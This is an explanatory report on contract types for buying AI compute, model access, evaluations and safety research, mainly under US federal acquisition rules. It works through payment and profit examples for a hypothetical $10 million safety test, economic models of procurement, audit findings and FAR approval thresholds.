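# Contract structures for buying AI compute, evaluation and safety services

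## What is being bought and who carries the risk

Organisations that develop, use or oversee artificial intelligence (AI) buy much of what they need from outside suppliers. They rent AI compute, which is the processor time, power, storage and networking used to train, run or test AI models. They pay for access to models that other companies have trained, and some hire specialists to test those models or research how to make them safer. The type of contract determines who pays if the work takes more hours or processors than expected.

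US government agencies can now regularly expect to test new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, before developers release them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government certain models for up to 30 days before any outside partner receives them, as Mingyan Liu explains in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The administration has since finished the framework for these reviews, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, though the official who confirmed it gave no details. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wrote that the process had until then run without published criteria or defined timelines. A firm that took on such a test would know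 little about its terms beyond the deadline.

It could not easily forecast the computing bill, which depends heavily on the model under test. Many current evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how safely it behaves) let the model work through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and starting again when something fails. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of running one software-engineering benchmark once at more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models and under $1,000 for the cheapest. Smaller tests cost far less. *CFAgentBench* (2026) estimates $35 to $57 for forty finance tasks, five attempts each, on two of Anthropic's models. But that estimate applies Anthropic's prices to the amount of text a different model processed, and a model that reasons at greater length would cost more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost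 of benchmarking rose even as the price of running models fell, probably because better models are larger and reason for longer.

### Three kinds of purchase

One example of buying compute for safety work comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency. Its AI testing centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), evaluates models for national security risks. NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference*, a February 2026 notice, sought companies that could run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reported that NIST wanted vendors able to set up newly released models quickly and scale usage rapidly. The quantity in such a purchase is uncertain because other people decide when the next model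 comes out and how much compute it needs. The unit price, per processor-hour or per unit of text, is usually known at signing but may look too high or too low a year later. Completion is comparatively easy to judge by whether the capacity was available at the agreed speed and reliability. There is still some room for argument, because NIST also asked for accurate and validated output, so a host would have to show that it was running the model faithfully.

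Access to a frontier model is normally sold at a listed rate, and how the buyer is charged can matter more than how much. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests AI agents on long forecasting exercises, ran two of the most expensive models through monthly subscriptions of roughly $220 each, and suggests that metered access, which charges for every unit of text, might have cost around ten times as much. A subscription puts the risk of heavy use on the seller, at least up to any limits the seller sets, while metering puts it on the buyer. Access can also stop. De Mooy reports that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days in summer 2026, and a customer who had prepaid for a year would have wanted a contract that covered the interruption.

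An agency may want a custom version of a model, such as one that runs on its own secure network or handles a specialised kind of document. The agency and the supplier can easily disagree about when that version is good enough, and they may not know how many engineers the job needs, or for how long, until work has started.

Evaluations and safety research are the hardest to specify. Paying for a run of an existing test is close to buying compute, with some expert time to check the results. Building a new test takes mostly expert labour and costs far more. In September 2025 NIST placed a one-year order worth up to $2,095,338 for new tasks to measure the cybersecurity capabilities of frontier models, according to the contract database HigherGov. That ceiling is nearly a thousand times the cost of the most expensive benchmark pass above.

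The time involved can be just as hard to predict. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with NIST's centre to measure how much models help with work that could be used for good or harm. The two announced their partnership in February 2025 and published the benchmark in October 2026. They may have spent some of those twenty months on other things, such as choosing the subject, but the whole period was far longer than a 30-day review. An agency that wants a tailored test ready for a particular model has to commission it long before the model exists.

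The buyer and the research team may have no agreed definition of when research is finished. A team studying why a model misleads its testers can work competently for a year and find nothing usable. American procurement rules allow for this with a contract that pays a fixed sum for a stated amount of effort, whatever the results.

### The officials and the rules

Few people can commit an American agency to any of these purchases. Part 2 of the *FAR Overhaul* defines a contracting officer as a person with the authority to enter into, administer or terminate contracts. The contracting officer can authorise a representative, in writing, to carry out specific technical or administrative functions. On an AI test, the representative may well be the person who understands the model. But an agency scientist who asks the testing firm for another week of experiments normally has no power to promise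 payment for it.

The FAR Overhaul rewrites the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for purchases by federal agencies. Agencies already apply the new text through temporary departures from the old one while formal rulemaking continues. The law firm Wiley, in *Decoding the FAR Overhaul*, expects some near-term uncertainty about which provisions govern a given purchase. The Defense Department also has its own supplement, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). A private company buying an AI evaluation follows neither rulebook but faces the same choice about who should carry the risk.

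The FAR allows fewer types of contract for commercial services than for work done specially for the government. A commercial service is, broadly, one of a kind that sellers offer competitively in the ordinary market, at catalogue or market prices and on standard terms. It is unclear whether a new AI evaluation qualifies. In a notice that SAM Daily (2025) reprinted, NIST treated the development of chemical and biological evaluations as a commercial service, although few customers outside government are likely to want such tests.

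### Price, cost and the three basic arrangements

The price is what the buyer pays, and the cost is what the seller spends on the work, including testers' wages, processor rental, and a share of management and office expenses. A buyer that agrees to repay the seller's costs repays only allowable costs, which are those the contract and the rules permit the seller to charge, and pays the seller's profit as a separate fee. The Government Accountability Office's glossary of federal budget terms (GAO 2005) describes an obligation as a definite commitment that creates a legal liability for the government to pay. The amount obligated can be much smaller than a contract's headline value. For example, the $2,095,338 in NIST's order is a ceiling, and the amount the agency has obligated at any moment may be well below it.

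Older wording of the regulation, in *16.101 General* (2025), distinguishes contract types by how much responsibility the seller takes for the costs and when, and by how much profit the seller can earn by doing well. The three basic arrangements show both differences.

Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer pays either a set price or one calculated by an agreed formula, up to a ceiling. In the strictest version, the price doesn't change with the seller's actual spending. A laboratory that quotes $300,000 to test the agency's new model loses $100,000 if the work costs $400,000 and keeps $100,000 if it costs $200,000. Part 16 of the *FAR Overhaul* makes fixed-price contracts the default and preferred choice. However, if nobody can estimate how much work a test will take, a careful laboratory would either quote for the worst case or decline to bid.

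Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the buyer repays allowable costs up to an estimate, usually with a fee on top, and so carries most of the risk of an overrun. The estimate is also a ceiling, which the seller exceeds at its own risk unless the contracting officer approves. Contracting officers may use this type only when they cannot define the requirement or estimate the costs well enough for a fixed price. The 30-day model test seems to meet that condition, though other rules may still exclude it. Some contracts divide an overrun between the two sides by formula. Another common compromise is the time-and-materials contract, under which the buyer pays fixed hourly rates that include the seller's profit, plus materials at cost, up to a ceiling. The regulation counts computer usage charges as materials, so a model test fits this form well, with the testers' time billed at hourly rates and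 the processors at cost. Because the seller earns more by working longer, the government has to supervise the work.

*Subpart 217.74* of the DFARS defines the third arrangement, an undefinitized contract action, as one where the parties have not agreed the terms, specifications or price before performance begins. The contract still binds both sides from the start. It can be a stand-alone letter contract or an order under an existing agreement. The Defense Department's version normally includes a not-to-exceed price, a provisional maximum that protects the buyer during negotiation. Definitization settles the final terms, specifications and price, and the rules set deadlines for it. The contract then becomes a fixed-price, cost-reimbursement or other ordinary type, so an undefinitized contract only postpones the choice between them.

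GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2007) warned that the seller has little incentive to control costs until the terms are settled. In *Letter Contracts*, the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Defense Department's buyers, lists immediate authority to begin work among the advantages of these contracts, and undefined terms and limited cost control among the drawbacks.

Two auditors have examined how the Defense Department handles these contracts. GAO works for Congress, and the department's own Inspector General is independent of the officials who sign them. Their audits cover defence purchases, many of them weapons and spare parts. These purchases share the urgency and missing price of AI testing, but they often involve hardware with a long production history, which a new evaluation lacks. Any lesson for AI is therefore an inference.

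### What the contract changes in a safety test

The most immediate effect is on when a test can begin. NIST published its notice about model hosting on February 24, 2026, took responses until March 10, and hoped to award a contract in the third quarter of the fiscal year (April to June). Even an award on April 1 would have come more than 30 days after the notice. An agency that started an ordinary purchase on the day a developer handed over its model would probably lose the whole review period, so it needs either an undefinitized contract or an arrangement that is already in place. Liu makes a similar point in proposing federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Liu concedes that this step would take more time and resources, but considers it manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

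An evaluator may not need to buy access to the model itself. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations under agreements with developers, who often supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST still has to find the testers and the processors.

The contract also affects how thorough the test is. On the finance tasks in *CFAgentBench*, models ranked in a different order when judged on a single attempt than when judged on whether they could do the same task correctly five times in a row. Safety testers often want the second measure, which takes more runs. Under a fixed price, every extra run reduces the testing laboratory's profit, so a buyer who wants five attempts per task should write that into the specification. Under cost reimbursement, the laboratory doesn't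 have this reason to stop early, but it also has little reason to drop uninformative runs. A buyer also can't easily set the budget by judging how hard the tasks look. In *CFAgentBench*, the tasks that people finished fastest were the hardest for the AI agents.

After the test, the buyer can insist only on what the contract provides for. It may want the full record of the model's answers, the right to repeat the test on the next version, or control over the questions. Control matters a good deal because a test loses its value once models have trained on it. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and that the developers of DualChem had kept its data out of circulation for that reason. NIST wanted companies hosting models for its evaluations not to retain the data. A buyer can obtain such terms more easily while several firms are competing for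 the work than from a laboratory already halfway through the test under a contract with its terms still open.

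## Choosing between a fixed price and reimbursed costs

Suppose an agency hires a laboratory to build a set of safety tests and run them on a new model. Both sides expect the work to cost the laboratory $10 million. It could cost $8 million if the test software works the first time, or $14 million if the laboratory has to rebuild it and repeat the runs. In every case, the laboratory delivers the same work to the same standard. The contract type determines how the two sides share the $2 million saving or the $4 million overrun.

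### Five contracts for the same job

Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the agency pays $11 million whatever the work costs. The laboratory makes $3 million if the work costs $8 million and loses $3 million if it costs $14 million. Each dollar the laboratory saves is a dollar of extra profit, so it has a strong reason to control costs. The agency gets none of that saving, and benefits from the laboratory's efficiency only if competition lowered the price before signing.

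A fixed-price incentive contract shares savings and overruns by formula. The two sides agree a target cost ($10 million), a target profit ($1 million), a ceiling price ($12.5 million) and a sharing ratio. With a ratio of 70/30, the agency bears 70 cents of each dollar above the target cost and keeps 70 cents of each dollar below it. The laboratory bears or keeps the other 30 cents. In millions of dollars:

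profit = 1 + 0.3 × (10 − cost)

price = cost + profit = 4 + 0.7 × cost, up to 12.5

If the work costs $8 million, the agency pays $9.6 million and the laboratory makes a profit of $1.6 million. If it costs $14 million, the formula gives a price of $13.8 million, but the agency pays only the $12.5 million ceiling, so the laboratory loses $1.5 million.

The laboratory begins to bear the whole of every extra dollar some way before its costs reach the ceiling. The price hits $12.5 million when

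4 + 0.7 × cost = 12.5, so cost = 8.5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 12.14

Contract specialists call this cost, about $12.14 million, the point of total assumption. The laboratory still makes a profit of about $0.36 million at that point, but each further dollar of cost reduces its profit by a dollar, and it loses money above $12.5 million.

A cost-plus-incentive-fee contract also has a target and a sharing ratio, but it protects the seller from a very bad outcome. Here the target fee is $0.7 million, the ratio is 80/20, and the fee can't fall below $0.3 million or rise above $1.1 million:

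fee = 0.7 + 0.2 × (10 − cost), between 0.3 and 1.1

The fee reaches its maximum at a cost of $8 million and its minimum at $12 million. Between those two costs, the laboratory keeps 20 cents of each dollar it saves. Outside that range, its fee doesn't change with its costs, because under Part 16 of the *FAR Overhaul* the seller receives all its allowable costs plus the minimum or maximum fee. If the work costs $14 million, the agency pays $14.3 million, which includes the laboratory's minimum fee of $0.3 million. The two incentive contracts therefore differ most when a job goes badly. At $13 million, a laboratory on the fixed-price version loses a dollar for every extra dollar it spends, while one on the cost-plus version loses nothing.

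Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the fee stays at $0.7 million, so the agency pays $8.7 million, $10.7 million or $14.7 million, depending on the cost of the work. The laboratory earns nothing extra on this contract by cutting costs. It has a mild reason to finish promptly, since the fee is 7% of the expected cost but only 5% of $14 million, and its staff could be earning another fee elsewhere. The contract may also require the laboratory to deliver a specified product, such as a final report, before it receives the whole fee. If that costs more than the estimate, the agency can pay the extra costs without raising the fee. It can also refuse, because the estimate is a ceiling, but it may then be left with an unfinished test. The agency has the same choice under the incentive-fee contract.

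For a time-and-materials contract, suppose also that 70% of the laboratory's spending goes on testers, who cost it $200 an hour, and 30% on processors. The agency pays $220 an hour for the testers and repays the processor bill at cost. If the job goes as expected, the agency pays $7.7 million for 35,000 hours of testing and $3 million for processors, and the laboratory makes a profit of $0.7 million. If the job takes 49,000 hours and $4.2 million of processor time, the laboratory's costs rise to $14 million and its profit to $0.98 million, because it earns $20 on every additional hour.

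The laboratory doesn't gain by paying its testers more, however, because the agency's rate stays at $220 an hour. If a shortage of specialists pushed their cost to $230 an hour, the laboratory would lose $10 on each hour worked. So the laboratory carries the risk that labour becomes more expensive, while the agency carries the risk that the work takes longer. The contract's ceiling limits the total payment, but an agency that needs the results may well raise the ceiling.

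The table gives the buyer's payment and the seller's profit in millions of dollars. For the last three contracts, it assumes that the agency approves all the extra spending.

| Contract | Cost $8m: payment / profit | Cost $10m: payment / profit | Cost $14m: payment / profit | What the seller gains by saving a dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm fixed price | 11.00 / 3.00 | 11.00 / 1.00 | 11.00 / −3.00 | A dollar |
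| Fixed-price incentive | 9.60 / 1.60 | 11.00 / 1.00 | 12.50 / −1.50 | 30 cents, or a dollar above $12.14m |
| Cost plus incentive fee | 9.10 / 1.10 | 10.70 / 0.70 | 14.30 / 0.30 | 20 cents between $8m and $12m, otherwise nothing |
| Cost plus fixed fee | 8.70 / 0.70 | 10.70 / 0.70 | 14.70 / 0.70 | Nothing |
| Time and materials | 8.56 / 0.56 | 10.70 / 0.70 | 14.98 / 0.98 | Loses 10 cents if it saves a dollar's worth of hours |

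### The ban on a percentage of cost

In the example, the time-and-materials laboratory earns 7% of whatever it spends. A cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost contract at 7% would pay it the same amounts. American law bans military and civilian agencies from using cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost contracts because the seller profits from its own waste. Each extra $1 million of spending would add $70,000 to the fee, whether the money went on useful tests, idle processors or overpriced staff.

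Time-and-materials contracts share part of this problem, but they reward only extra hours. The laboratory makes no profit on processors, and it loses money if it pays its testers more than the agreed rate allows for.

A fixed fee does not violate the ban, even though buyers often calculate it as a percentage of the estimated cost, because it becomes a set sum when the parties sign. A seller could still try to inflate the estimate beforehand, but the agency would be checking its figures and, in a competition, rivals would be offering lower ones.

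The ban also applies to subcontracts. Every federal contract that isn't firm-fixed-price must prohibit the seller from paying its suppliers a fee set as a percentage of cost. Without that rule, a laboratory whose costs are reimbursed could rent processors from a cloud company that earned more as the bill grew, and would have little reason to object because the agency would pay. These rules don't stop private companies from agreeing to such terms, so a company that buys AI testing should look for them in its suppliers' contracts as well as its own.

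### Cost control, risk and private information

Suppose the $8 million and $10 million outcomes each have a 40% chance and the $14 million outcome has a 20% chance, so that the average cost is $10 million. The agency then pays $11 million under the firm fixed price and an average of $10.7 million under the fixed fee. The firm fixed price therefore costs the agency $0.3 million more on average, which is roughly an insurance premium.

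A laboratory with only a few contracts might not survive a $3 million loss, so it would probably want a larger premium to accept a one-in-five chance of one. A government that signs thousands of contracts can offset overruns on some with savings on others, so it can often carry the risk more cheaply. But a laboratory that recovers all its costs has little reason to hold them down. If reimbursement raised the average cost by more than $0.3 million, the fixed price would be cheaper.

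McAfee and McMillan (1986), in *Bidding for Contracts*, modelled this choice for a government that takes sealed bids and can't see how hard the winner works to limit costs. They found that sharing costs spreads risk and also makes the bidding more competitive.

Suppose two laboratories bid for a test that one could do for $8 million and the other for $12 million. Under a firm fixed price, the cheaper laboratory can bid just under $12 million, if it guesses its rival's costs correctly, and make almost $4 million. Now suppose the agency repays 70% of costs and asks each laboratory to bid only for a lump sum on top. The expensive laboratory needs $3.6 million to cover its share and the cheaper one needs $2.4 million. The cheaper one wins by bidding just under $3.6 million, and the agency pays about $9.2 million instead of almost $12 million. But the winner now bears only 30% of its costs, so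 the agency has to weigh any resulting waste against this saving. In McAfee and McMillan's model, the best contract is usually an incentive contract, which repays part of the costs. It can also be a fixed price, but it is never cost-plus.

Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, also concluded that buyers should usually share costs, because the firm knows more than the buyer about how cheaply it can do the work. Insurance is not the reason, since both sides in their model are indifferent to risk. In the simplified version in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), a background paper for that year's economics prize, a firm's cost is its underlying cost minus the savings its manager achieves by effort. The buyer sees only the result, so it can't tell whether a high bill comes from a difficult job or a lazy manager.

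Each firm announces the cost it expects, and the buyer then pays

payment = lump sum + share × (actual cost − announced cost)

The lump sum and the share of any overrun that the buyer repays both depend on the cost the firm announces. A share of zero makes the contract a fixed price, and a share of one means the buyer repays every dollar of overrun. The buyer has to choose a set of offers that gives each type of firm a reason to announce its expected cost truthfully.

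An agency may have only one laboratory to buy from and not know whether the work would cost that laboratory $8 million or $12 million. A single fixed price would have to be at least $12 million to be sure of a deal, which would give a low-cost laboratory a $4 million profit. The agency could instead offer a choice between a shared contract, which pays 70% of costs plus $3.6 million, and a fixed price of just over $9.2 million. A high-cost laboratory would lose money at the fixed price, so it would take the shared contract and break even. A low-cost laboratory would make $1.2 million on the shared contract and slightly more on the fixed price, so it would take the fixed price. The drawback is that a high-cost laboratory would bear only 30 cents of each dollar it spends, so it would work less hard to keep costs down.

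In the full model, only the most efficient firm gets a pure fixed price. Every other firm shares its costs with the buyer and makes less than the ideal effort. All but the least efficient firm earn more than they need to take the job. The buyer accepts some waste because eliminating it would mean overpaying efficient firms. Overpayment matters when public money is costly to raise, since taxes discourage useful activity. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concludes that unnecessarily high costs aren't always evidence of a badly designed contract.

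No contracting officer could calculate the ideal set of offers for a new AI test, because that would require knowing how costs vary among all the laboratories that might do it. Offering only a choice between a fixed price and full reimbursement may be good enough. The Academy cites a 2003 result by Rogerson that, under certain assumptions about firms' costs and efforts, this choice captures at least three-quarters of the benefit of the ideal scheme.

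The *FAR Overhaul* lets a contracting officer ask bidders to propose an alternative contract type, so an agency could ask laboratories to quote both a fixed price and an estimate of the costs to be reimbursed for the same test. A laboratory that has built similar tests would have more reason to choose the fixed price, but a laboratory might also choose it because it plans to do less thorough work.

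The Academy adds that the buyer can use stronger incentives when it is less uncertain about the firm's efficiency, for example because several firms are bidding or it can compare the firm with similar ones. Published figures on the cost of running common AI benchmarks would also reduce this uncertainty, but they would help much less with a test that nobody has built before.

### Work that changes after signing

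In both 1986 models, the buyer knows what it wants. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) starts instead from the difficulty of describing the work. The buyer has to pay for a detailed design, and a less complete design leads to more renegotiation later. The paper bases its model on facts about private construction and finds that buyers prefer cost-plus contracts for more complex projects.

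An AI test can run into the same trouble. Suppose the developer supplies a new version of its model three weeks into the work, and the agency wants the laboratory to test that one too. Under a fixed price, the specification covers only the old version, so the agency has to negotiate a change. It no longer has rival bidders, and the laboratory holds the half-built test. If the extra work would cost $1 million, the laboratory might hold out for $1.5 million, and the test might stop while the two sides argue. Under a reimbursed contract, the laboratory can continue working and bill the $1 million, perhaps with an adjustment to its fee. A fixed price gives the laboratory a reason to control its costs, but also a reason to resist every change it isn't paid for.

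Cost-plus contracts are common even though the best contract in McAfee and McMillan's model is never one of them. This is partly because an incentive contract has a target cost, and each change in the work gives the two sides a reason to argue about moving the target. In an earlier draft, Bajari and Tadelis (1999) also found that buyers prefer cost-plus when finishing sooner is worth more. If their reasoning carries over from buildings to software, cost-plus would suit a new test of an unreleased model in a 30-day review, where the work is likely to change and finishing sooner is worth more. In their 2000 draft, they conclude that buyers do better to make the most complex products themselves. By that logic, a government testing centre should keep its least predictable evaluations in-house and buy the more routine ones.

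*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, by Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, estimates that the cost of adapting to changes in highway paving contracts, defined broadly, averaged about 10% of the winning bid. Losses from bidders' private information and local market power, the focus of most economic research on procurement, were much smaller. Paving is a well-understood job with detailed specifications, so a new AI evaluation seems likely to need more changes. Even at the same rate, changes to a $10 million evaluation would cost about $1 million. Applying the result to AI is an inference, since the study covers only paving.

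### What happened to labour costs on Navy orders

A US audit, GAO's *Navy Contracting* (2026), examined professional support, such as systems engineering, that the Naval Sea Systems Command bought for its ships and submarines. The command spent about $21 billion on these services over six years, through orders that approved companies competed for. These were generally cost-reimbursement orders, including cost-plus-fixed-fee ones.

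Labour costs on ten orders that GAO examined closely had risen $152 million, or about 60%, above the estimates made at award, which implies original estimates of roughly $250 million. GAO doesn't give the contract type of each order, but the labour data come from lines on which the companies billed their costs, so the government was paying the higher rates as they arose.

The 60% figure doesn't represent Navy orders in general. GAO picked the ten orders from those with the largest rises in hourly labour rates, to find out what drove the rises. In the wider group of 389 ongoing orders, almost two-thirds had average labour rates above the estimate, and 106 had exceeded it by at least 15%. Among the 267 orders that GAO could analyse by bid, the average rise was about 13% and was similar whether or not the winner had made the cheapest offer. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the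 60%, because total labour costs also depend on the number of hours.

Some of the increases came from the Navy's decisions. One order supported uncrewed surface ships, and the work turned out to be more complex than the Navy had described to bidders. The two sides agreed to use more senior staff, and rates for eight of the order's sixteen kinds of labour rose more than 50% above the estimates. In another order, a company supported trials in which each step depended on earlier results, and unexpected findings led to longer or additional trials. AI evaluation is similar, because a surprising result in one set of runs is often the best reason to do another.

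Other increases came from the labour market. Officials attributed increases on five of the orders to inflation. On some, companies had to pay more to attract and keep people with scarce qualifications. In one case, the rates for three kinds of information technology worker more than doubled on average. Rises in the Department of Labor's minimum rates for some occupations were a significant cause on two orders.

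Under a firm fixed price, the company would have borne the higher wages, unless the price was tied to a wage index, and would presumably have charged for that risk in its bid. The Navy would still have had to pay for most of the changes in its requirements, through a negotiated price increase. Much of the 60% might therefore have appeared under any contract type, so it doesn't measure how careless companies become when someone else pays. GAO had no matching group of fixed-price orders for comparison.

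The review does show how much work the buyer has to do when the contract gives the seller little reason to save. Before award, the command makes its own estimate of each bid's probable cost, because a company isn't bound by a low estimate. Officials said that companies often submit deliberately low estimates to win work. They argued that the fixed fee discourages this, presumably because a lower estimate means a lower fee. That deterrent seems weak, because the maximum fee on these orders is generally 8%, so cutting an estimate by $1 million reduces the company's fee by at most $80,000 and might win it the whole order.

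After award, a rise of more than 15% in the average labour rate triggers a review of the causes. Nine of the ten orders exceeded that threshold. The command acted or planned to act on five of them, for example by asking for less experienced staff, and decided that intervening on the other four could harm the work. Officials can also give a company a poor rating for cost control, which other agencies will see when the company next bids. They rated three of the ten companies marginal. Even so, the Navy chose to extend all ten orders, partly because replacing a company that knew the work would cost too much. A laboratory that has built a test for an agency would be similarly hard to replace, so the threat of losing the next order might not restrain its spending much.

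### Separating the contract from the work

Selection bias distorts comparisons of overruns on reimbursed and fixed-price contracts, because agencies use cost reimbursement, as the rules require, for work that is hard to estimate. Overruns would be larger on that work even if the contract type had no effect on behaviour. Suppose an agency buys ten repeat benchmarks at fixed prices and ten new tests on reimbursed terms. The repeat jobs cost the laboratories 5% more than expected and the new ones 40% more. The agency might conclude that reimbursement adds 35 percentage points to the overrun, but the new tests would have been just as unpredictable under a fixed price.

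Laffont and Tirole's model suggests another source of bias. If efficient firms choose fixed prices, those contracts will look cheaper partly because more efficient firms hold them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that this makes simple comparisons between contract types unreliable.

Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2002), in *Incentive regulatory policies*, found a setting where these problems were smaller. Using data from 1985 to 1993, they studied 59 city transport networks in France, each with one operator on either a fixed-price or a cost-plus contract. The choice of contract seemed to depend more on local history than on the operator's efficiency. Cities renewed contracts automatically, and only 1.1% of arrangements changed type in the nine years. They also tested whether the less efficient operators had ended up on cost-plus contracts, and found no significant sign of it.

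After accounting for the scale of the networks, Gagnepain and Ivaldi estimated that average cost was about 4% lower under fixed-price contracts than under cost-plus contracts. The unadjusted average was 1.30 times higher under fixed prices because of differences in scale. Fixed prices also did little for the worst performers. The 16 networks with the least excess cost were all on fixed prices, but those with the most were split almost equally between the two types.

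The 4% depends on their model, in which a manager who recovers every cost makes no effort to reduce it, though that model did fit the data much better than an ordinary cost equation. On the $10 million test, 4% is about $0.4 million, slightly more than the $0.3 million average premium that the agency paid for a fixed price. The two contracts would therefore cost almost the same, and a single expensive renegotiation would make the fixed price the worse choice. But bus services change little from year to year, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for AI evaluations. Gagnepain and Ivaldi suggest that fixed-price contracts require better-informed regulators, and a buyer of a new kind of test usually isn't well informed.

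An agency also has difficulty learning from its own contracts, because it sees only what it pays. If the job costs $14 million under the firm fixed price, the agency's records show a payment of $11 million and no overrun. The $3 million loss appears only in the laboratory's accounts. Under the fixed fee, the same job appears as a $4 million overrun. To compare the two fairly, the agency would need to know what the laboratory spent in both cases, and a firm-fixed-price contract gives the laboratory no particular reason to disclose its costs.

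## Checking which contract types the rules allow

The FAR limits which of the five contracts an American agency can use for its $10 million safety test, depending on what the agency is buying, who is selling it and how closely the agency can supervise the work. Most of the criteria are in Part 16 of the *FAR Overhaul*, in a version that the FAR Council, the officials who maintain the regulation, issued in July 2026.

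### Defining the work and estimating its cost

The contracting officer must use a firm fixed price when the risk is minimal or reasonably predictable. Running an established benchmark on one more model would normally meet that condition, because earlier runs show roughly what the next one will cost, but building a new benchmark often wouldn't.

An agency can use cost reimbursement when the work is too vague or its cost too uncertain for a fixed price, but the uncertainty has to rule out "any type of fixed-price contract", including the fixed-price incentive contract. An agency that could agree on a target cost and a ceiling price, as in the earlier example, would struggle to justify reimbursing every cost.

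The test for using a time-and-materials contract is stricter when the work isn't commercial. The contracting officer must find in writing that no other contract type, including cost reimbursement, is suitable.

A firm-fixed-price, level-of-effort contract pays a fixed sum for a stated amount of effort. Under the regulation, the two sides must agree on that amount in advance, and the agency needs reasonable assurance that less work wouldn't achieve the intended result. That assurance can be hard to get for safety research, because a team might find the flaw it is looking for in the first month.

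When one part of a job is unpredictable, the officer must still consider a fixed price for the rest. Any departure from fixed prices also requires a written explanation and a plan to move towards them in later purchases. An agency might therefore reimburse a laboratory's costs for building a new test, then want a fixed price for repeating it on the next model. That is reasonable, since the first round shows what the work costs.

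### The ban on reimbursing the cost of commercial work

Agencies may not use cost reimbursement to buy commercial products or services, no matter how uncertain the cost is. For a service to count as commercial under Part 2 of the *FAR Overhaul*, sellers must offer it in substantial quantities and on ordinary market terms. Support for a commercial product, such as installation or training, also counts if the seller offers similar services to the public at the same time on similar terms.

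A product is commercial if it is of a type that private buyers customarily use and the seller has sold it or offered it for sale to the public. It remains commercial after modifications customarily available on the market, or after minor changes for the government that don't significantly alter its function.

Rented processors and model subscriptions fit these definitions easily. Custom work on a model may fit too, because many companies pay suppliers to adapt models to their own documents. The same job for an agency would probably count as a customary modification or a commercial service. The agency then couldn't reimburse the supplier's costs, even if neither side knew how many engineers the job would need. It would have to use a fixed price, perhaps adjusted for changes in labour or material costs, or a time-and-materials contract.

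Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul* allows time-and-materials contracts for commercial services only if the agency holds a competition and sellers commonly offer the service to the public on those terms. The contracting officer must also find that a fixed price is unsuitable and must set a ceiling. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, is stricter. Its *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* requires the agency head to approve such a contract whatever its value, unless the service supports a commercial product or is an emergency repair.

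Evaluations are harder to classify. A laboratory that sells standard tests to many AI developers at a list price probably provides a commercial service, while one that designs a test for a single agency probably doesn't. But Part 12 also lets the head of an agency treat a purchase as commercial if it would help defend against or recover from a cyber, nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack. A test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen arguably qualifies. The agency could then use simplified buying procedures for purchases of up to $15 million, which might be faster, but the ban on cost reimbursement, the contract type that best suits an unpredictable test, would presumably apply.

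An early classification can also bind later buyers. At the Defense Department, an item bought under commercial procedures is normally treated as commercial in later purchases. An officer who disagrees has to ask the head of the contracting activity, the senior official in charge of the buying office, for a review.

### The seller's accounts and the agency's staff

A seller on a cost-reimbursement contract needs an accounting system that can track that contract's costs separately during the work. A laboratory that runs the agency's tests and its own research on the same rented processors would have to record which project used which hours. A fixed-price incentive contract also requires adequate accounts, because the final price depends on actual costs. A firm-fixed-price contract has no such requirement, so a small laboratory with simple bookkeeping may find it the easiest type to accept despite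 the risk.

The agency must show that it has enough people to award and manage the contract. An official at least one level above the contracting officer must approve a written plan, and the agency must name a representative to monitor the seller's performance and cost controls. For a safety test, the representative would need to judge whether another thousand runs were useful or wasteful. If an agency hires an outside laboratory because it has few AI specialists, the same shortage may keep it from meeting the staffing requirement.

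An agency with good specialists could also use their judgement to add an award fee to a fixed price. The fixed price covers the work and a normal profit, and officials decide how much of the extra fee the seller has earned. A testing laboratory could earn more for unusually thorough work, which would offset the incentive a fixed price gives it to stop after the minimum number of runs. The agency must show that the benefits justify the cost of judging the work, and it cannot pay an award fee if overall performance is less than satisfactory.

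### Executive Order 14402

On April 30, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14402, which makes fixed prices the default and requires senior approval for large contracts of other types. Under Part 16, the head of the agency must approve a written justification for contracts worth at least:

- $100 million at the Defense Department
- $35 million at NASA, the space agency
- $25 million at the Department of Homeland Security
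- $10 million at any other agency

The agency head can delegate this decision only to the agency's chief acquisition officer or another senior political appointee.

The reimbursed version of the $10 million test has an estimated value of $10.7 million, including its fixed fee. If NIST were the buyer and no exception applied, the Secretary of Commerce or a delegate would have to approve the contract. The Defense Department could buy the same test without this approval. NIST could avoid needing it by agreeing a fixed price for $1 million of the work, because only the remaining $9.7 million would count towards the threshold. Agencies can sign contracts with several companies at once without this approval, but they need it for each large order they place under those contracts on non-fixed-price terms.

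The White House order *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* requires contracting officers to justify every non-fixed-price contract to the agency head, whatever its value. Part 16 of the regulation requires this only for contracts at or above the thresholds, and justifications for smaller ones stay in the agency's files. The regulation also extends the approval requirement to level-of-effort contracts, even though the order uses Part 16's definition of fixed price, and Part 16 lists these contracts as a fixed-price type.

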